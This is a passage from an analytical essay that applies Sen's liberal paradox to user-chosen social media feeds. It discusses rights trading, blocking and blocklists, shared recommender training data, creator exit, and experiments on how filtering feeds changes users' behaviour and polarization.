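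The approach also takes the list of permitted actions as given. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura acknowledge that they leave aside how society should decide which actions to permit. In later work that Suzumura describes, he and Pattanaik tried to fill this gap by letting people rank outcomes together with the systems of rights that produce them. Ana could then prefer choosing feed X herself to having the platform assign it to her. Ben could have views about whether Ana should have a block button. They would need a collective procedure to settle that, because the button can't exist for one of them and not for the other.

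## The view that the conflict can be removed by limiting rights or trading them

Describing rights as permitted actions removes the cyclic ranking, but Ana and Ben still end up with "only Ben" when both would prefer "only Ana". Some theorists would suspend a right when using it hurts somebody badly enough. Others would let people trade their rights. Both proposals start from the observation that Sen's conflict requires externalities. In this literature, an externality is any choice whose result somebody else likes less, so the term includes nosy objections as well as effects on other people's own feeds.

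### Measuring an objection

Saari and Petron measure the strength of a preference by counting the options that lie between two others in a person's ranking. In the three-state example, Ana ranks "neither" first, "only Ana" second and "only Ben" third. Her preference for "neither" over "only Ana" has strength 0 because no option lies between them, and her preference for "neither" over "only Ben" has strength 1 because one does. When a decisive person picks X over Y, the choice imposes a strong negative externality on anyone who ranks Y above X with a strength of at least 1. Strength does not measure how much that person would suffer.

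By this measure, Ana and Ben each hurt the other. Ana's right puts "neither" above "only Ana", but Ben ranks "only Ana" above "neither", with "only Ben" in between. Ben's right puts "only Ben" above "neither", but Ana ranks "neither" above "only Ben", with "only Ana" in between.

Saari and Petron prove that this happens in every cycle of Sen's kind, and Ana's case shows why. Ana prefers "neither" to "only Ana", which is the step she decided, and "only Ana" to "only Ben", as everybody does. Her ranking is transitive, so she also prefers "neither" to "only Ben". She therefore disagrees with the cycle's remaining step, which puts "only Ben" above "neither", and she ranks "only Ana" between the two.

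Saari and Petron state the result for everyone in society, including people who are decisive over nothing. Piggins and Salerno point out that this is too broad. Only decisive people are sure to suffer a strong negative externality. Suppose Cal, who is decisive over nothing, ranks the states "only Ana", "neither", "only Ben". He disagrees with the cycle twice, but each time about two options next to each other in his ranking, so he suffers no strong negative externality.

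If rankings can contain ties, even decisive people in a cycle may avoid strong negative externalities. Piggins and Salerno prove that each such person suffers either at least one strong negative externality or at least two weak ones. A weak externality is a disagreement over options with nothing ranked between them. In one of their examples, four people with one right each rank five options, with several ties. Their rights and one unanimous preference produce a cycle, but everyone suffers only weak externalities. Such examples need at least four options, so the result for Ana and Ben's three states still holds.

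Ties matter because they are common. Anyone with only private preferences has many of them, and few people would strictly rank all 25 states that arise when two users each choose from five feeds.

### Suspending a right when its use hurts others

Saari and Petron propose letting a decisive person settle a pair only if the choice would not impose a strong negative externality on anyone. If all rankings are strict, the remaining rights and the Pareto condition never produce a cycle. Under this rule, Ana and Ben would both lose their rights. Only their shared preference for "only Ana" over "only Ben" would then constrain the platform, so it could choose either "only Ana" or "neither". They would still lose their rights if the platform could also let both of them watch, because each would then be decisive over two pairs, and all four of their choices would impose a strong negative externality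 on the other.

The guarantee fails in Piggins and Salerno's five-option example. Nobody in it suffers a strong negative externality, so nobody would lose a right, and the cycle would remain.

Saari and Petron compare their remedy to laws against loud music in public. The authorities act only if somebody complains, and since complaining takes some effort, a complaint is a rough sign that the noise really bothers someone. They also argue that the debate over Sen's theorem has focused on the rights of decisive people and neglected the people their choices hurt. This argument is persuasive for loud music but less so for the feed example, where it would be odd to call Ben a victim of Ana because she isn't watching a channel she dislikes.

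The remedy also suspends rights that cause no conflict. Suppose Ana minds the channel more in her own feed than in Ben's, so she ranks the states, from best to worst, "neither", "only Ben", "only Ana", while Ben's ranking stays the same. They now disagree about every pair, and there is no cycle. But Ben still ranks "only Ana" above "neither" with another option in between, so Ana loses the right to keep the channel out of her own feed. Of the 36 possible combinations of their strict rankings, only two produce a cycle, but in ten Ana, Ben or both would lose a right.

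Saari and Petron accept that others could refine the rule. Every cycle contains at least two choices that impose strong negative externalities, and reversing one of them breaks the cycle. They suggest comparing how many people each choice hurts. A platform that did this would suspend the right behind the choice that hurts the most people, which would tend to protect popular tastes better than unpopular ones.

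Saari and Petron's basic rule would give everyone on a large platform a veto over everyone else, because Ben would lose the right to choose his reading if even one stranger disliked it strongly enough. Sen had complained that Hillinger and Lapham's liberalism protected people only when nobody objected. Saari and Petron's rule disregards weak objections, but that may not be much of an improvement among millions of strangers.

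Adding a single option can also make an objection strong. Suppose Ana would slightly prefer Ben to skip the channel, whatever is in her own feed, and ranks no other state between "Ben skips it" and "Ben watches it". Her objection is weak and Ben keeps his right. The platform then adds a setting that shows only short clips from the channel, and Ana ranks "Ben sees clips" between the other two. Her objection is now strong, although she feels the same as before.

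Ana could also get this result by lying. Saari and Petron define strong negative externalities by people's sincere rankings, but a platform has only the rankings people report. Suppose Ana's true ranking, from best to worst, is "neither", "only Ben", "only Ana", and Ben's is "only Ben", "neither", "only Ana". If both are honest, Ben keeps his right and the outcome is "only Ben". If Ana claims to rank "only Ben" last, Ben loses his right. The outcome is then either "neither", which is her favourite, or "only Ben", the same as if she had been honest. Under the liberal rule, she has no such reason to exaggerate.

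### When concern runs one way

Nobody's rights need limiting if people's concerns for each other follow a certain pattern. In *Sen's Theorem and Externalities*, Campbell and Kelly (1997) consider social states that are lists of individual matters, where every combination is possible. They find that the conflict between rights and the Pareto condition depends on a particular kind of cycle of externalities. The conflict disappears, even in an infinite society, if we can number people so that concern runs in only one direction through the numbers.

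Parents and young children come close to this. Suppose a mother would rather watch the partisan channel herself than have her son watch it, while he wants to watch it and doesn't care what she sees. If each chooses freely, he watches and she doesn't. She is unhappy, but he has what he wants, so no other state is better for both.

Suppose a cycle included a unanimous preference, with each step leading to a state ranked above the previous one. At the unanimous step the son gains, because everyone does. At any other step, only one person's feed changes, and that person prefers the change. The son gains if the feed is his and is indifferent if it is hers. He would therefore gain at least once and never lose, yet end up where he started, which is impossible.

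This argument needs only one person with private preferences, which makes the conflict look easier to escape than it is. A platform with a billion users surely has someone who doesn't care what Ana and Ben watch. That person is indifferent between "only Ana" and "only Ben", so the preference for "only Ana" isn't unanimous and Sen's Pareto condition doesn't apply. But Ana and Ben would still both be better off with "only Ana", and nobody else would mind, so free choice would violate the stronger Pareto condition that Ju used. By contrast, if concern runs only one way, free choice satisfies even the stronger condition, provided nobody is indifferent between two feeds for themselves.

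The conflict can return when people's concerns about each other's viewing form a circle. If the son wanted his mother to watch the channel even more than he wanted to watch it himself, they would be in the same position as Ana and Ben. A circle can also include several people, as when Dee, Eli and Fay each objected to another's viewing. Supporters of rival parties often worry about what the other side is reading, so such circles are probably more common on a platform than in a family.

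### A deal between Ana and Ben

If Ana and Ben both prefer "only Ana", they could agree to bring it about. Objections like this go back to the 1970s. Bernholz (1975) challenged Sen's conclusion in *Is a paretian liberal really impossible*, and Sen replied in the same issue. The economist James Buchanan also wrote a critique in the mid-1970s, which Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) lists as published only in 1996. Buchanan held that when people choose separately, nobody has chosen the result, and it should stand unless the people involved agree to change it. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* defends a similar view of rights and accepts that everyone may dislike the result.

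Harel and Nitzan formalized the idea in *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox* (1987) as a scheme in which people exchange the rights themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben swap controls, so that Ana sets Ben's feed and Ben sets Ana's. Ana keeps the channel out of Ben's feed, and Ben puts it into hers. The result is "only Ana", which both prefer to what they got by choosing for themselves.

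Sen was not convinced, partly because somebody has to enforce a deal that Ana and Ben would each gain by breaking. For the original story, he imagined a policeman calling on Prude to check that he was reading the book. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, concludes more broadly that the law can't avoid making value judgements by leaving everything to private agreement, because the deal is a contract that the state would have to enforce.

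A trade of rights is easier to enforce for feeds than for books, since a platform could lock both users' settings for a month. The platform could keep the channel in Ana's feed, but it couldn't make her pay attention to it or stop Ben from watching it on another account. The lock would also prevent Ana from removing something she dislikes from her own feed, which user-chosen feeds were supposed to let her do.

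Fines are another possibility. Saari and Petron borrow a scheme from Sieberg's study of criminals, who rely on a third party to enforce their bargains because they can't go to court. The enforcer charges both sides a fee, fines a cheat and compensates the victim. Suppose the platform charges Ana and Ben 0.5 each when both keep the deal. If only one breaks it, that person pays a fine of 2 and the other receives 1.5. If both break it, neither pays or receives anything. The table applies these amounts to the payoffs from the earlier example, with Ana's result listed first.

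| | Ben keeps the deal | Ben breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps the deal | −1.5, 1.5 | −1.5, 1 |
| Ana breaks the deal | −2, 1.5 | −2, 1 |

Each now does better by keeping the deal, whatever the other does. Both are also better off than under free choice, which gives them −2 and 1, though they would not be if the fee were more than 1.

Sen also doubted that people who value liberty would sign such a contract. Ben may wish that Ana watched the channel and still think it wrong to bind her to it. A defender of contracts can answer that Ben then doesn't prefer "only Ana", all things considered, so no unanimous preference is frustrated. This seems right if "preference" includes everything that leads a person to choose. If it means only what Ben would like to happen, he can prefer "only Ana" and still refuse the deal. In *Rights*, his reply to a 1996 symposium, Sen (1996) noted that the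 paradox can influence how people interpret "preference" and "unanimity", as it does here. On his reading, a refusal to sign shows that people can care about something other than getting the outcome they both like better.

Defenders of free contract have a strong reply. If Ana's right means that her ranking must always determine what is in her feed, she can't trade that right away, and a right that its holder may never give up restricts the holder too. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), which reviews the debates of the 1970s and 1990s, concludes that Sen's critics in both periods found his liberalism rather illiberal. Still, the freedom to trade doesn't guarantee that people will reach an agreement or keep it.

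### Waivers and repeated dealings

Gibbard proposed a solution that needs no contract. A person waives a right if using it would lead others to make choices that leave that person no better off than under the option they refused. Ana has a right to "neither" over "only Ana". But if she uses it, Ben can use his right to move from "neither" to "only Ben", which she likes less than "only Ana". She therefore waives her right, and society can rank "only Ana" first, "only Ben" second and "neither" third, without a cycle.

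Ana's waiver is not enough if both can watch. If the channel is in her feed, Ben would like to see it too, and "both" is the state she likes least. By Gibbard's reasoning, Ben should also waive his right, because if he insisted on "both", Ana would filter the channel out again and leave him with "only Ben". But each waiver is safe only if the other person sticks to theirs, so Ana and Ben need to trust each other as they would under a contract. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* describes Gibbard's proposal, and another by Julian Blau, as ways of weakening the notion of a right until it fits the Pareto principle. It proposes further weakenings but notes that they also have deficiencies.

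Trust is easier between people who expect to deal with each other again. Suppose Ana and Ben choose their feeds every week and have informally agreed on "only Ana". If Ana filters out the channel this week, she gains 1. But Ben can start watching it next week, and if the agreement collapses, she is worse off by 1 every week from then on. If she values each week at a fraction *d* of the week before, her future loss is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, or *d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 1 when *d* is more than one half. Ben faces the same calculation, so the agreement can hold without outside enforcement if both are patient enough.

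Saari and Petron show that this kind of retaliation, known as tit for tat, is possible in every cycle of Sen's type. By their theorem, anyone who imposes a strong negative externality can also be made to suffer one. They hope this will support Sen's suggestion that liberty ultimately depends on people respecting each other's personal choices. But if Ana watches a channel she dislikes because Ben will retaliate if she stops, that hardly seems like respect for personal choices.

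Tit for tat also requires each person to notice what the other does and be able to respond. Saari and Petron give the example of smoking in restaurants in the 1980s, when smokers bothered non-smokers who could not retaliate. Users who keep their feed settings private are in much the same position as the smokers.

### Bargaining among millions of users

People who worry about a partisan channel usually have a large audience in mind, not one acquaintance. Suppose a million strangers watch it, which lowers Ana's payoff by 2 in total, while watching it herself would lower her payoff by 1. If one stranger offered to stop watching in return for her starting, she would gain two millionths and lose 1. She would come out ahead only if more than half a million people made the offer together. They would all have to want Ana to watch, find each other, agree on terms and check that everyone kept to them.

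Other people who dislike the channel would also benefit from the deal, so each would prefer that someone else watch it. Some viewers might hold out for better terms once they knew the others had agreed. A deal can also create new externalities. If Cal would rather Ana didn't watch the channel, her bargain with Ben makes him worse off, and he may want a bargain of his own.

The conflict can become more common as the population grows, even though large groups seldom agree unanimously on anything. In *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, Dougherty and Edward simulated people with random tastes over 50 options, which make 1,225 pairs. Three people agreed unanimously on about 432 pairs on average, while 41 people agreed on fewer than four. When each person was decisive over one randomly chosen pair, the share of trials with a contradiction still rose from 1.5% with three people to 27% with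 41 and 70% with 60.

Dougherty and Edward explain that contradictions in the larger groups came mainly from rights that clashed with each other, not with unanimous preferences. The computer assigned rights at random, so a person could have a right over something unrelated to them. They also ran a version closer to feeds, in which three people each had one yes-or-no matter of their own. Every ranking of the eight possible states was equally likely, and two-thirds of the trials produced a contradiction. But random rankings make people extremely nosy, since they give a stranger's matter as much weight as one's own. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common such conflicts are among real users, but it suggests that they need not be rare when people care that much about each other's choices.

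A community could avoid negotiating millions of separate deals by agreeing in advance on which choices to protect. In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), Mueller finds that constitutional rights of this kind can produce a similar paradox, but that it will be unlikely and leave people only slightly worse off if the writers of the constitution protected the right actions. Choosing a feed is a good candidate for protection if most people care more about their own feed than about anyone else's. If many people care more about what others read, protecting that choice will leave more of them where Ana and Ben started, and most of them will have no practical way to bargain out of it.

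## Whether one user's choices change what other users see

Ana and Ben's conflict over the partisan channel came entirely from their opinions about each other's feeds. On real platforms, one user's settings may also change what another user sees. The proof in favour of free choice excluded this possibility by assuming separate control.

One user's choice can change what others see if it affects the controls over a conversation, the data that ranking systems learn from, or the people who write the posts, because users of a social network share all three. Zuckerman and Brickman think this is uncommon with middleware, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

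### Blocks, hidden replies and blocklists

Until 2022, blocking someone on Reddit worked like muting them. If Ana blocked Ben, she stopped seeing his posts, but he could still read and answer hers, which made blocking nearly useless against harassment. Engadget's *Reddit 'revamped' its block feature so blocking actually works* describes the new version. Ana's posts and comments now look to Ben as though she had deleted them, and he can't open her profile or respond to her. Moderators she blocks can still read what she posts in the communities they run. Ana can still open Ben's posts, which appear collapsed, so that she can report him if he harasses her.

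The old block changed only Ana's feed, while the new one also changes Ben's. It can change Cal's feed too, although Cal has blocked nobody and nobody has blocked him. If Ana posts a false claim that Ben would have corrected, Cal now reads the claim without the correction.

Soon after the change, a Reddit user reported testing this by posting false stories and blocking the people who objected. Later false posts went largely unchallenged. One informal trial can't show how common the tactic is, but it could work wherever few people check claims. If a forum has 10,000 members and only 20 of them regularly check claims, someone who blocks those 20 ends that checking of their own posts for everyone else.

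Moderators have complained about similar behaviour. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 threads from two forums where Reddit moderators ask each other for help. One moderator described users who post an insult and immediately block its target. Onlookers assume the target has no answer, when the target can't see the insult. Another asked how moderators were supposed to police this when they can't see who has blocked whom. The threads were all about hate and harassment, and moderators tend to bring their hardest problems to these forums, so the study shows that people misuse blocks in this way but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

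On Bluesky, a block stops all future mentions, replies and reposts between the two accounts, according to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024). If Ana blocks Ben, Cal never sees the replies Ben would have written to her. But if she only hides a reply Ben has already written, Cal can still open it.

Bluesky users can publish lists of accounts for others to mute or block. Suppose 5,000 people subscribe to a blocklist that includes Ben. He can no longer reply to them, so their readers miss whatever he would have said. If they had subscribed to a mutelist instead, only they would have stopped seeing him. Whoever maintains a popular blocklist therefore affects conversations among people who may never have heard of the list.

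Bluesky's blocks are public, so researchers can study them in bulk. In *Who's Blocking Whom?*, Galbiati, Bono and colleagues (2026) examined more than three million blocks and over 260 million interactions. Only about 5% of blocks followed a recent direct interaction between the two accounts. The share rose to about 22% when the researchers also counted pairs connected through a third account, excluding third accounts with very many connections. People who block a critic in retaliation usually do so soon after the critic replies to them, so such blocks are probably a small minority. Still, 5% is about 150,000 blocks, and blocking an account can prevent future arguments even if there was no recent interaction.

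Blocking someone over a false post can also leave fewer people to challenge it. Nieman Lab (2022) reported on a simulation in which 986 volunteers in Germany were much more likely to block or unfollow a friend for sharing misinformation if they disagreed with that friend politically. They tended to excuse like-minded friends. On Bluesky, blocking someone, unlike unfollowing them, prevents a reader from replying to the false post, and the readers who remain are the ones most inclined to leave it unchallenged.

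The case for strong blocks is that they protect people. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) studied people who had encountered abuse directed at disabled people. Most participants felt that blocking resolved hateful interactions, though a few said it could provoke more abuse from other users. Those who used word filters complained that the filters hid harmless comments and missed hateful ones. A word filter on one's own feed affects nobody else, but filters seem to have protected these participants less well than blocking did.

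A mute has a similar weakness. If Ana mutes a harasser, he can still post abuse under her photographs for her friends to read. A block prevents this, but it also prevents Ben's correction, because it works the same way on harassers and critics. Some narrower controls might help. One participant in the ableism study wanted to block somebody in her Facebook group without removing them from it, because they might still have a right to take part. Reddit could also let moderators see blocks, which would expose a user who blocked every critic. But moderators would also see whom a victim of harassment had blocked, and some victims might not want that.

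Ranking posts on the reader's side would not undo the effect of a block, since no filter can show Cal a reply that Ben could not write. Hidden replies still exist, so Cal could see them by using an app that ignored Ana's decision to hide them. That would give him more control over his feed but weaken Ana's control over her thread.

These controls clearly affect third parties, because platforms designed them to. How much they change what people read overall, let alone what they believe, is much less certain. The Reddit evidence consists of one informal test and complaints from some moderators, and the count of Bluesky blocks doesn't show how many replies the blocks prevented.

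### Ratings and clicks that train other people's feeds

A filter that hides chosen words needs no information about other users, but a system that predicts what Ana will like learns largely from what other people have liked. Reisman's claim that filtering has few network effects fits word filters much better than predictive ones.

Votes are the simplest example. One moderator quoted by Tabassum and colleagues believed that two or three former members were persistently downvoting a community's posts. Most posts on its main page had no upvotes or a negative score. If the moderator was right, a few people had changed the page for everyone who sorted it by votes.

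The effect is harder to see when a system learns from thousands of people's choices at once. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They study a single AI model that serves everybody and learns from people's choices between pairs of options. Their examples include chatbot answers and kidney allocation, not social media feeds, but their definition also fits a shared ranking model.

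They define the participation alignment externality as the change in one person's welfare when the training data includes another person's choices. For the effect of person *n* on person *m*, the formula is

Γₙₘ = *U*ₘ(θ̂) − *U*ₘ(θ̂₋ₙ) = θₘ · (ψ − ψ₋ₙ)

θ̂ is the model trained on everybody's data, and θ̂₋ₙ is the model trained without *n*'s data. *U*ₘ is the welfare *m* gets from a model, compared with one that chooses at random. The second version of the formula gives the same result in terms of features, such as how recent a post is. θₘ lists how much *m* values each feature, and ψ lists how strongly the model's choices favour each one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

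Suppose Ana and Ben share a model that ranks pairs of posts. Half the pairs contain a reasoned post and an angry one, and the other half contain a newer post and an older one. Both users prefer newer posts, but Ana prefers reasoned posts and Ben prefers angry ones. Ben has rated both kinds of pair, while Ana has rated only the pairs with a reasoned post and an angry one. The model follows each of them half the time when their ratings conflict, and picks at random when it has no ratings for that kind of pair.

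| | What Ana gains from getting her way | How often she gets it without Ben's data | How often she gets it with Ben's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned or angry post first | 6 | Always | Half the time |
| Newer or older post first | 2 | Half the time | Always |
| Ana's average welfare, compared with random choice | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Without Ben's data, Ana gains 6 × ½ = 3 over random choice on the first kind of pair and nothing on the second, for an average of 1.5. With his data, she gains nothing on the first kind and 2 × ½ = 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Ben's externality on Ana is therefore 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. In the feature version, ψ₋ₙ is (¼, 0) and ψ is (0, ¼), so the externality is again 6 × (−¼) + 2 × ¼ = −1.

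If Ana cared more about newness, so that the two gains were 2 and 6, the same data from Ben would raise her welfare from 0.5 to 1.5. His externality would then be +1.

Ben's data hurts Ana by making the model follow his taste for angry posts, but it also helps her by supplying ratings where she has given none. If Ana had her own ranking model, she could use his ratings of newer and older posts and ignore the others. Her welfare would then be (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is higher than in either column of the table. She would still depend partly on Ben, because her welfare would fall back to 1.5 if he stopped sharing his ratings.

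Shared training data also brings back an incentive to misreport, which nobody had when each person's choice affected only their own feed. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences, a person can gain by acting as though their preferences were stronger than they are. Exaggerating helps only if the data reflects how strongly people feel, rather than just which option they prefer. Clicks probably reveal some of that strength, so Ana might get more reasoned posts by clicking on every one she saw, whether or not she wanted to read it.

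Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on four sets of human choices. One set came from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. A model with standard training left some of these people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. So did a model designed to maximize everybody's total welfare.

The measurements of one person's effect on another are less reliable. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's choices into two random halves and estimated all the externalities from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, where each person had answered hundreds of questions. In the other three datasets, where people had answered far fewer questions, the correlation was 0.46 for food donations, 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for trolley problems, which ask whom a vehicle should hit if it can't avoid everyone. The kidney estimates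 are therefore fairly trustworthy, while the trolley estimates are mostly noise. A large platform may have thousands of clicks from each user, so it could perhaps measure these effects better than the researchers did.

They also set a minimum level of welfare for everybody. This protected the people whom the shared model had served worst, but it lowered average welfare. A few people accounted for almost all of the externalities, because accommodating their unusual preferences made the model worse for everyone else. This result favours user-chosen feeds, since people with unusual tastes don't lower others' welfare in this way if each of them can have a separate ranking.

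Software on the reader's side can still produce this kind of externality, depending on what information it uses. A newest-first feed avoids it. MySky produces it even though readers set the weights, because it finds posts partly through what other people have liked and what is popular across the network. Keeping everyone's ratings on their own devices would prevent one person's taste from distorting another's ranking, but it would also prevent people from borrowing useful ratings.

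Shared data can certainly have these effects, because the effects follow from how such systems learn. But the figures from Wojtowicz and colleagues come from other kinds of decisions, so they don't show how large the effects are in feeds.

### Creators who leave and posts that nobody tests

The earlier notation for feeds held the pool of posts fixed. In practice, what people choose to read affects what others write later, and therefore which posts are available for a filter to rank.

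Suppose 100 users choose between a comedian and a local reporter, and the reporter needs 30 regular viewers to stay in business. Twenty users get 5 units of welfare from watching the reporter and 1 from watching the comedian. The other 80 get 3 from the comedian and 2 from the reporter. If everyone watches their favourite, the reporter has only 20 viewers and goes out of business, and those 20 watch the comedian instead. Total welfare is 80 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 260. If ten of the comedian's fans watched the reporter instead, the reporter would stay in business, and the total would be 70 × 3 + 10 × 2 + 20 × 5 = 330.

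Martin Mladenov and colleagues analysed this kind of problem in 2020, using a model where content providers leave unless they get enough engagement. They showed that always matching each user with the best available provider can work badly in the long run, because providers that some users depend on may leave. A system that plans ahead can do better by sending those providers enough users to keep them from leaving.

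In a 2023 paper, Daniel Huttenlocher and colleagues model a platform that both users and creators can leave. In the example, the 20 users who lost their reporter might quit, and other creators would then lose part of their audience. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that a system that gives each user the best current match can produce arbitrarily little engagement compared with one that accounts for both kinds of departure. They also prove that even getting close to the best plan is computationally intractable in general.

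Both results concern a central recommender that serves each user's immediate interest. User-chosen feeds would often do the same, since people usually pick a filter for what it shows them now. But a platform that ranks everything by engagement can also drive the reporter out. People who choose their own filters might find the reporter more easily, so the models don't show that user choice is worse for creators than what most platforms do now.

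The reporter's closure also differs from Ana and Ben's conflict over the channel. Without payments, free choice is Pareto efficient here, even though it gives a lower total, because the ten comedy fans would each lose 1 by switching. If each of the reporter's 20 fans paid 1, they could give the ten comedy fans 2 each for switching, and all 30 would be better off. The reporter could instead charge a subscription, which would be simpler and might make the extra viewers unnecessary.

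Grayjay strips out YouTube's advertisements, so even 30 viewers might not keep the reporter in business if they watched through it. Zuckerman and Brickman ask whether Grayjay would be acceptable if it carried only videos whose creators had agreed. This would answer the creators' objection, but YouTube and its advertisers would still lose revenue. Zuckerman and Brickman also suggest that Tournesol, which leaves the advertisements in place, might reduce advertising revenue because its recommendations are less compelling and people may watch for less time.

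New posts raise a related problem, because somebody has to read them before anyone knows whether they are good. Suppose 100 readers have the same taste, and each new post has a 20% chance of being good. A good post is worth 5 to each reader, and a bad one wastes time worth 2. The first person to open a post has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so everyone would rather filter out posts that nobody has rated. If they all do, no new post gets a rating, and everybody gets 0.

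They could take turns instead. Over 100 posts, each reader would test one and lose 0.6 on average. Of the 99 posts tested by others, each would read only the good ones, for an average gain of 0.2 × 5 = 1 per post. Each reader's average total gain would be 98.4. But any one reader would do slightly better by skipping their turn while the others took theirs. Free choice is therefore Pareto inefficient, as it was when only Ana and Ben could filter out unrated posts.

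The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Johannes Hörner studied how a recommender can get people to do this testing. In their 2018 model, the best system recommends a new product to some users more often than the evidence justifies. Users follow the recommendations because they can't tell these tests from recommendations based on good reviews. This would be hard to do with a filter that readers can inspect and edit, since each reader would have a reason to remove the tests.

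Moving all the ranking to the reader's side would therefore not solve the problem of supply and could make it worse. No central system could direct viewers to a struggling reporter or spread the testing of new posts among many readers. Readers could still do some of this voluntarily. A popular custom feed might reserve one place in fifty for unrated posts and tell its subscribers why, and some would probably consider that a fair exchange for the other 49.

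The models show how individual choices can reduce the number or quality of posts, but not how often this happens. The outcome depends on how large an audience creators need, whether they have other income and how many people enjoy trying new things. Some people write for a few friends and would keep posting whatever filters strangers used. The risk is greater for work that is expensive to produce and has a small audience, such as local reporting.

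## Whether what one user sees affects others through that user's behaviour

A newest-first feed that learns nothing from other users and blocks nobody seems to satisfy separate control fully. It could still affect other people if it changes how its reader behaves. Suppose Ana's feed leaves her angry and she writes a harsher reply to Ben than she otherwise would. Her settings are *a*, her feed is *f*(*a*), and what she writes after reading it is *w*(*f*(*a*)). If Ben's settings are *b*, his feed is *g*(*b*, *w*(*f*(*a*))), which depends on Ana's settings even though the software doesn't use them to build his feed. As with a block, Ben can care about Ana's settings without being nosy, because they affect what he sees.

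For Ana's feed to have much effect on others through her behaviour, it has to change what she does, and that change has to reach someone else. Researchers have run several large experiments on whether feeds change users' behaviour, but they have much less evidence about whether those changes reach other people.

### Hiding toxic posts

The most direct evidence comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants. It hid anything that a classifier predicted more than 30% of people would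 call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. This removed about 7% of what the platforms offered and cut the average toxicity of what these participants saw by 73%.

Participants spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of about 9%, and 0.6 fewer on YouTube, with no significant change on Twitter. But they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, where the extension hid nothing.

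The result that matters most to other people is that the average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The extension never hid participants' own posts, so the drop came from a change in what they wrote. There was no significant effect on YouTube, where people mainly watch videos.

These percentages reflect small absolute changes, because most posts were mild to begin with. On Twitter, the average score fell by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a mean of 0.075. Part of the explanation may also be that someone who argues mostly with rude strangers will have fewer arguments if the rude posts disappear.

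Two much larger trials, with 100,000 participants each, found no such effect. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, studied Nextdoor, a network on which neighbours use their real names. In the first trial, the filter hid an offensive comment only after somebody had reported it, and views of such comments fell by 12%. In the second, it scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial found a significant change in how much participants wrote or in how many offensive posts and comments they produced.

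The two sets of results may be compatible. The second Nextdoor filter used a much stricter definition of offensive, and such posts were rare on the platform anyway. In the group without the filter, only about one post view in 1,700 was of an offensive post, so removing nearly all of them would hardly change the feed. The browser extension, by contrast, hid roughly one item in 15. Grüning and Katsaros also counted clearly offensive posts instead of measuring average tone, so they could have missed a general shift from sharp to polite. Still, each of their trials had more than a hundred times as many participants as the browser-extension experiment. Hiding toxic posts may make a reader's own writing milder if the feed contained a good deal of toxicity, but the evidence for this is one fairly small experiment.

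People also spread other people's hostility by sharing it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment in India, distinguishes two ways a changed feed can reduce toxic sharing. Users may view fewer posts, or they may become less likely to share the toxic ones they see. Viewing fewer posts accounted for more of the reduction. Other users of the platform benefit either way, but people who have lost interest in one platform may share toxic posts on another instead.

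### Partisan hostility and political views

Besides toxicity, hostile or antidemocratic political content in a feed might change how people treat each other. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*; *Science* published the study in 2025. They used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model flagged political posts that contained at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence.

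The study lasted ten days, and the extension did not change the feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so that they saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes, though given the margins of error, the effects could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four degrees. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they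 scrolled, but this had faded by the final survey.

It is less clear whether participants behaved differently. They did not post or reply significantly more or less. Those who saw less hostility reshared 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in their control group, and those who saw more reshared 1.07%, against 0.52%. Neither difference was significant, but the experiment was too small to settle whether resharing changed. Piccardi and colleagues think that any real effect is probably small. But a reshare puts a post into other people's feeds, so if the rate really did double, many others would notice.

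*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension gave each participant either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two of these favoured posts with qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion, much like the constructiveness score in MySky. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters, by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small change compared with how much people differ from each other. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own side and the other side narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

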